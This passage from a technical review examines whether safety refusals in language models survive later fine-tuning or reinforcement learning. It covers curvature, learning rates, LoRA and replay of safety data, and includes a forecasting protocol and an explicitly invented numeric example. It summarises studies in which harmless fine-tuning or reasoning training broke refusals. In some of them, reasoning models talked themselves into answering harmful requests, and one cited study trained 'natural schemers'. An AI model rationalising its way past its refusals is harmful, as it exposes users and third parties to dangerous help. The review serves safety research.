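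These findings don't refute the link between curvature and survival. Survival depends on how a model handles the same kind of inputs after its weights change, and curvature describes how a loss responds to a change in weights. For small changes, curvature therefore bears directly on survival. It bears only indirectly on generalization, which concerns how a model with unchanged weights handles new inputs.

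Some of the criticism still applies, because sharpness often reflects the learning rate used in training. A correlation between sharpness and survival could therefore come from some other effect of the learning rate. In the CLIP models, fine-tuning with higher learning rates produced flatter solutions but worse results on unusual images, which Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute to larger changes in the pretrained features. A later training run can likewise reach a flat solution after destroying an old behaviour.

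Confidence also distorts sharpness measurements, because scaling up a classifier's outputs lowers its measured sharpness once it fits the training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the outputs to a standard spread. The same correction might make refusal measurements more informative, because safety training leaves models very confident. Different definitions of sharpness can also rank the same models in opposite orders, so a forecaster should choose a definition before seeing the results.

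### A test protocol

The first five steps use short pilot runs on a sample of the new data. The forecast is then about a full run that has not started.

1. **Fix the behaviour test and its judge.** Choose the requests, the prompt format, the sampling settings and the judge, and keep them the same throughout. Include harmless requests to detect a model that refuses everything. With 330 requests and an attack success rate of 16%, the choice of requests alone gives an uncertainty of about 4 points either way.

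2. **Run a small grid.** Three learning rates and two batch sizes are enough to show whether the behaviour is sensitive to either. Save frequent checkpoints.

3. **Compare at matched loss.** Use held-out loss on the new task, because a general conversation score like the one Kim and colleagues used doesn't measure how much of that task the model learned. To compare starting models, Watts and colleagues found the lowest loss each could reach and took the highest of these as the common target. If one model reaches 1.10 and another only 1.16, the target is 1.16. For each model, they reported the least forgetting among runs that reached the target.

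4. **Repeat with different seeds.** Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, from a set trained identically except for the random seed. The models in this set did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but on one set of harder questions their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. A difference between two single runs could therefore be chance.

5. **Measure distance and curvature.** Record how far each pilot moved the weights, the slope of the behaviour loss in that direction, and its directional curvature. Then check whether the quadratic estimate matches the rise in behaviour loss in the pilots. If it fails there, it is unlikely to work for a longer run.

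6. **Record the forecast.** Write down the expected ranking, the smallest difference that would count, and what simpler rules predict, such as "the higher learning rate does more damage". A forecast that agrees with the simpler rules can't show that measuring curvature helped. Sheikh registered predictions for the reasoning experiments, and Su and Zhang's failed forecasts were informative because they had registered them beforehand.

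7. **Check recovery after the full run.** Train briefly on a few examples of the behaviour, and do the same to a model that never had it. Faster recovery than in this control is evidence that the later run suppressed the behaviour rather than erasing it.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is choosing between two ways to train a chat model on support tickets. Run A trains all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00001. Run B trains only the attention weights, at 0.00002. The developer runs three pilots of each, stops them at the same held-out loss, and averages the results.

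| Pilot measurement | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gradient term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Directional curvature of refusal loss | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Estimated rise in refusal loss | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Actual rise in refusal loss | 0.16 | 0.10 |

For run A, the estimate is 0.01 + ½ × 0.6² × 1.0 = 0.19. Both estimates are close enough to continue. The developer expects the full runs to move the weights 1.5 times as far in the same direction. This multiplies the gradient term by 1.5 and the curvature term by 2.25, giving an estimated rise of 0.42 in run A and 0.20 in run B. The developer's initial grid also included runs with higher learning rates, which did more damage. In those runs, attack success passed 10% once the refusal loss had risen by about 0.3.

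The developer records a forecast that run A will end above 10% and run B below it, with a gap of at least 5 points. The learning rate and the distance moved both predict the opposite ranking, so the result will show whether curvature adds any predictive value.

After the full runs, again stopped at equal held-out loss, the attack success rates are 19%, 24% and 17% for run A (20% on average) and 6%, 12% and 9% for run B (9% on average). Refusals of harmless requests have not changed. The forecast ranked the two runs correctly, and the simpler rules did not. But the refusal loss in run A rose by 0.71 instead of the forecast 0.42, so the developer should not rely on the method to predict the size of the damage. One correct ranking is also weak evidence, since guessing would be right half the time. Guessing would get five rankings in a row right only once in 32 tries.

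Ten refusal examples then reduce run A's attack success rate to 1%. The same examples reduce the rate to 3% in a model that never had safety training, so the recovery is weak evidence of whether the refusals were suppressed or erased. The developer chooses run B and keeps the behaviour test as the condition for release.

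## How far the results extend to frontier-scale post-training

The evidence on curvature and forgetting comes mostly from models far smaller than the ones leading developers release. Kalra and colleagues note that most sharpness studies use models with no more than around 10 million parameters. The table gives the model sizes for the main results, including the reinforcement learning results discussed below.

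| Evidence | Model sizes (parameters) | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of stability in language models | 22 million to 7 billion | None |
| Preparing the base model | 15 million to 8 billion | Supervised |
| Muon compared with Adam | 30 million to 7 billion | Supervised |
| Refusals after harmless fine-tuning | 1 to 8 billion | Supervised |
| Repeated solutions and reasoning | 9 to 35 billion | Supervised, with LoRA |
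| General abilities after reinforcement learning | 1 to 8 billion | Reinforcement learning |
| Weights changed by reinforcement learning | 1.5 to 30 billion | Reinforcement learning |
| Refusals after reasoning training | 0.6 to 32 billion | Supervised, reinforcement learning or both |

The 35-billion-parameter model in Sheikh's experiments is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its weights for each token. After the instruction stress test, the once-trained version solved 91.0% of the problems and the drilled version 50.8%, so the ranking from the smaller model held. But the test also halved the accuracy of the base model, which had no reasoning training, so it was much harsher at this size.

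### How frontier training differs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, trained with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, for a total of 5.3 million responses. By comparison, 25 updates on Alpaca were enough to break refusals in experiments by Guo and colleagues. The DeepSeek run started from a base model with no safety training to lose, so it is not evidence about whether post-trained behaviours survive.

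Some large models are also trained with a different optimizer. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was pretrained with Muon. Qu and colleagues tested a change of optimizer only in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

A forecast based on the small experiments assumes that a later frontier run is supervised, that it contains no examples of the behaviour, and that gradient noise works as it does in supervised training. It also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting point and that the optimizer doesn't change between stages. Most of these assumptions may not hold under reinforcement learning.

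### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method they tried dozens of settings and kept the runs with the best trade-off between new and old abilities. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on older abilities as the model learned. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting when it reached similar scores on the new tasks, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in older abilities.

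Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just written. Suppose a model gives a correct short answer 40% of the time, a correct long answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. A reward for correctness raises both correct answers in proportion, to 80% and 20%. Supervised training on a dataset of long answers raises the long answer to 100%. Both models are now always right, but their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from the original model are

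- ln 2 = 0.69 after reinforcement learning, and
- ln 10 = 2.30 after supervised training.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. This is a form of implicit bias, since many other solutions also earn the full reward.

They also found that the KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting. In the language models, a curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation. To compare it with other predictors, they took a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing, trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

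| Predictor | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the new model from the old, on the new task | 96% |
| The same divergence with the two models swapped | 93% |
| Squared weight change, weighted by Fisher curvature on the old task | 58% |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 58% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted weight change is close to the quadratic estimate of damage, but it did much worse than a measure that uses no data from the old task. This is disappointing for forecasts based on curvature. However, the network trained until it had fully learned the new task, so its weights may have moved too far for a local estimate to work.

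The KL measure describes only the later run, so it gives the same value for every old behaviour. It can help rank runs, but it can't explain why 100 Alpaca examples damaged refusals so much more than science knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals, and they say the link between KL divergence and forgetting is unknown at frontier scale.

### An effect of the data more than the optimizer

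Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two main ways. The model writes its own responses, and it learns from wrong responses as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the science task. Reinforcement learning that used only correct responses preserved old abilities about as well as the full method. SimPO, a preference-training method, used both good and bad responses written in advance and caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

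Two further experiments in the small network also suggest that the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the answers the network was trained on. Supervised training on answers from the reinforcement-learning model gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning, and supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence gave a better one. A developer could therefore in principle get the advantage without reinforcement learning.

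Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and tested for forgetting on other tasks, including two sets of safety prompts. Reinforcement learning improved the new task without a noticeable average drop on the other tests. Supervised training on correct responses written by the original model caused more forgetting for a similar gain. Removing the explicit KL divergence penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference, but it mattered for Llama on instruction following. Generating new responses at the start of each pass over the data was enough to substantially reduce forgetting in supervised training.

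Their toy model, which represents old and new knowledge as two separate peaks in a distribution, suggests when this protection could fail. When the model being trained could form only one peak, reinforcement learning lost 70% of its overlap with the old peak and supervised training lost 64%, for equal gains on the new one. When it could form two, supervised training lost 12% and reinforcement learning almost nothing. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect a behaviour only if the model can change its answers on the new task separately from that behaviour. Feng and colleagues' linear network, in which early exposure protects a skill by giving it separate features, leads to a similar conclusion.

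The learning rate still matters. When Chen and colleagues used supervised training on the original model's responses, a rate of 0.0001 gave good results on the new task but caused severe forgetting. A rate of 0.00001 caused less forgetting, but the model never caught up on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. They show only these two rates for this comparison. A wider search might have narrowed the gap between supervised and on-policy training, as it did when Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with self-distillation, another on-policy method. This objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried many settings.

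Large runs are also less strictly on-policy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how, in training spread over many machines, some machines generate responses with weights that are several steps old. Its training method also omits the KL penalty, as does other recent work. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study the effect of using old weights, but a delay of a few steps probably does little harm, since Chen and colleagues saw a benefit from refreshing responses only once per pass.

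### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning also leaves many more of the stored weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared released models with the versions they started from. Supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92%. In the fairest comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.3%.

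Much of this difference comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A stored weight of 0.02 changes only when the accumulated update exceeds about 0.00006. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam would need about 60 steps in the same direction to change it. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit weights and got the same performance with no sparsity. The number of unchanged weights is therefore a poor guide to what a model will forget.

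Where the changes occur may be more informative. Zhu and colleagues approximated each weight matrix using its largest singular components and defined its principal weights as the largest entries of that approximation. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. It also rotated the matrix's top singular directions less than supervised training did. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. When the researchers rotated some layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs, the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers. The starting weights therefore help determine where the changes occur.

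Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a path through directions of low curvature. Measuring curvature would have taken too much computation, so they used principal weights instead, relying on earlier evidence that changing these weights damages reasoning. It is unclear whether this substitute works for refusals. They found that two models trained on preference data, with DPO and SimPO, had also mostly changed weights outside the principal ones. If preference training installs refusals in the same way, later reinforcement learning could change the weights that hold them, but the experiments did not test this.

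The optimizer does affect these changes. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.5 on mathematics with AdamW and 70.0 with plain SGD when it could write long responses. AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99%. The SGD results are surprising because SGD usually works badly for language models, and in the supervised experiments of Liu and colleagues, models trained with it forgot much more than those trained with other optimizers.

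One reason may be that gradients keep a more consistent direction in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the cosine between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, where the gradients had almost no shared direction. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.000001, 10,400 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.01, while the same number of steps in random directions would typically move it by only 0.0001. A model may therefore stay closer to its starting point during a long reinforcement-learning run than one would expect from the number of steps. The study did not measure forgetting, so it remains unknown whether SGD preserves refusals better in this setting.

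### Whether refusals survive reasoning training

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested refusals before and after reasoning training. On average across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 after supervised training. They conclude that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards maintains safety.

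The results for individual models support a more cautious conclusion. The table shows the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, which has 1,000 requests and is by far the largest of the five sets.

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
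| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

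On this set, the average fell only because of the two runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that already answered most harmful requests. Harmful answers became more common in all three reinforcement-learning runs that started from a chat model. The rise in the 32-billion-parameter model is too large for the choice of requests to explain, though its results on the four smaller sets hardly changed. Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised training, but the supervised models learned from long solutions written by other models, so the runs differ in data as well as method.

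Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, a proof that safety stays the same if, for each prompt, the chance that a response earns a reward is unrelated to whether it is safe. This condition should hold for harmful requests if only the training tasks earn rewards. But the proof treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on mathematics can therefore change the model's answers to harmful requests even though those answers never earn a reward, and a forecast has to predict that change.

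Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report much greater damage. They tested open reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Attack success rates were below 5% for the baseline models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. In many of the failures, the model's reasoning justified answering, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal card details was a security tester. When asked directly, the reasoning models still recognized 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, so their knowledge of harm had survived.

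Their list includes two models they describe as trained only by reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict Cho and colleagues. But Zhu and colleagues' checkpoint list shows that one of these, UniReason, started from a base model, and the other, from NVIDIA, started from a model that had already had supervised reasoning training. Neither case shows that reinforcement learning removed refusals from a safety-trained chat model. The Olmo 3 results also suggest that reinforcement learning does little damage to safety, since unsafe answers were only slightly more common after it than after supervised fine-tuning.

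These studies suggest that refusals usually survive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks better than they survive supervised training on reasoning texts. None of the studies varied the learning rate or measured the curvature of the refusal loss, so they don't show whether optimizer theory could have predicted the difference.

### Noise and batch size in reinforcement learning

Batch size has a less clear meaning in reinforcement learning, because a batch contains several responses to each question. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, divide gradient noise into differences between prompts and differences between responses to the same prompt. For B prompts with K responses each, the variance of the average gradient is

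b/B + w/(BK),

where b is the variance between prompts and w the variance within them. If b is 1 and w is 16, a step with 32 prompts and 16 responses each has a variance of 0.063. With 128 prompts and 4 responses each, it falls to 0.039, although both steps use 512 responses. Reusing old responses adds further noise. The ratio of learning rate to batch size therefore can't be carried over from supervised training without knowing how the batch is made up.

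Noise may also have little effect on which solution training reaches. Vyas and colleagues found that when a model sees each example only once, noise mainly slows training. Reinforcement learning is similar because the responses are always new, but not identical because the questions can repeat.

### What LoRA can learn

Thinking Machines tested LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each. In supervised training on small and medium datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. On larger datasets, low ranks ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. In some cases, LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches. With 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap in loss widened as the batch grew, and raising the rank did not help. The researchers think this happens because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which changes how learning proceeds.

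The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained LoRA at only four times their full fine-tuning rate, which makes it more likely that LoRA preserved refusals in their runs partly by learning less.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the rewards contain. If each response provides one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights. By the same reasoning, they predict that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.

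In these experiments, even a rank-1 change was enough to teach mathematical reasoning. The experiments measured learning and not forgetting, but this result strengthens the case against relying on low-rank updates to protect earlier behaviours.

### Safety data in later stages

The small experiments usually leave the behaviour out of the later run entirely, but developers can include examples of it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simple model why this matters. Suppose a model gives the old kind of response with probability β and the new kind with probability 1 − β, and the two never overlap. If a share λ of the training examples are of the old kind, the part of the supervised loss that depends on β is

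−λ ln β − (1 − λ) ln(1 − β).

This is lowest when β = λ. With no old examples, the best solution is β = 0, so the old behaviour disappears completely even though no example opposes it. If 5% of the examples are old, the model keeps giving the old response 5% of the time.

Real models can do better than this because they can match the kind of response to the prompt. Replaying 6.25% of the original solutions removed nearly all of the drilled model's extra loss. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model, which then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

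Developers can also train for safety again afterwards. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning for safety made reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. One model's score on difficult science questions rose from 49.2 to 49.7, compared with 47.5 after supervised safety training.

### Two readings of the evidence

The geometry found in small models may persist in large ones. Sharpness rises during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model much as it does in tiny networks, and repeated solutions made reasoning fragile in a 35-billion-parameter model. In *RefusalGuard*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its refusals as severely as the smaller models did, though this was after training on harmful data.

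There is little evidence for this reading from large models. Only one study discussed here, the test of 29 learning-rate schedules, varied optimizer settings in a model of more than 30 billion parameters, and it found little effect at equal training loss. The effects may also be weaker, though still present, in larger models. Larger models had wider basins, and extra pretraining made the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model worse after fine-tuning but not the 7-billion-parameter one.

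Alternatively, the data mix and repeated safety training may matter so much at frontier scale that the optimizer has little visible effect. A few dozen safety examples can undo damage that changes to the learning rate only reduce. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), versions of Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model with relevant results, still complied with almost no harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and scored only modestly lower on one refusal test.

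A good result at the end of a pipeline doesn't show that the optimizer was unimportant. Safety may have fallen during one stage and recovered in the next, or the developers may have chosen gentle training settings after earlier runs went wrong. Explanations based on the data mix and on loss geometry also overlap, because the data mix changes the geometry. Kalra and colleagues found that adding pretraining text to the later run lowered the curvature of the pretraining loss along the model's updates.

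How well the results apply to a large model depends on who trains it. A laboratory that controls every stage can add safety data, test the result and repeat the safety training, so the data mix is likely to have more influence than the learning rate. A company that fine-tunes a released model on its own support tickets usually has no access to the original safety data. Its run is likely to be short, supervised and without replay, which makes it much closer to the small experiments even if the model is very large.

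A direct comparison would train one large chat model on the same harmless task in four ways, at a high or low learning rate and with or without a small share of safety data. Each run would stop at the same loss on that task. If refusals survived equally well at both rates when safety data was included, the data mix would be the better predictor of whether they survive. If the higher rate still clearly weakened refusals, the results from small models would carry over even to pipelines that include safety data.
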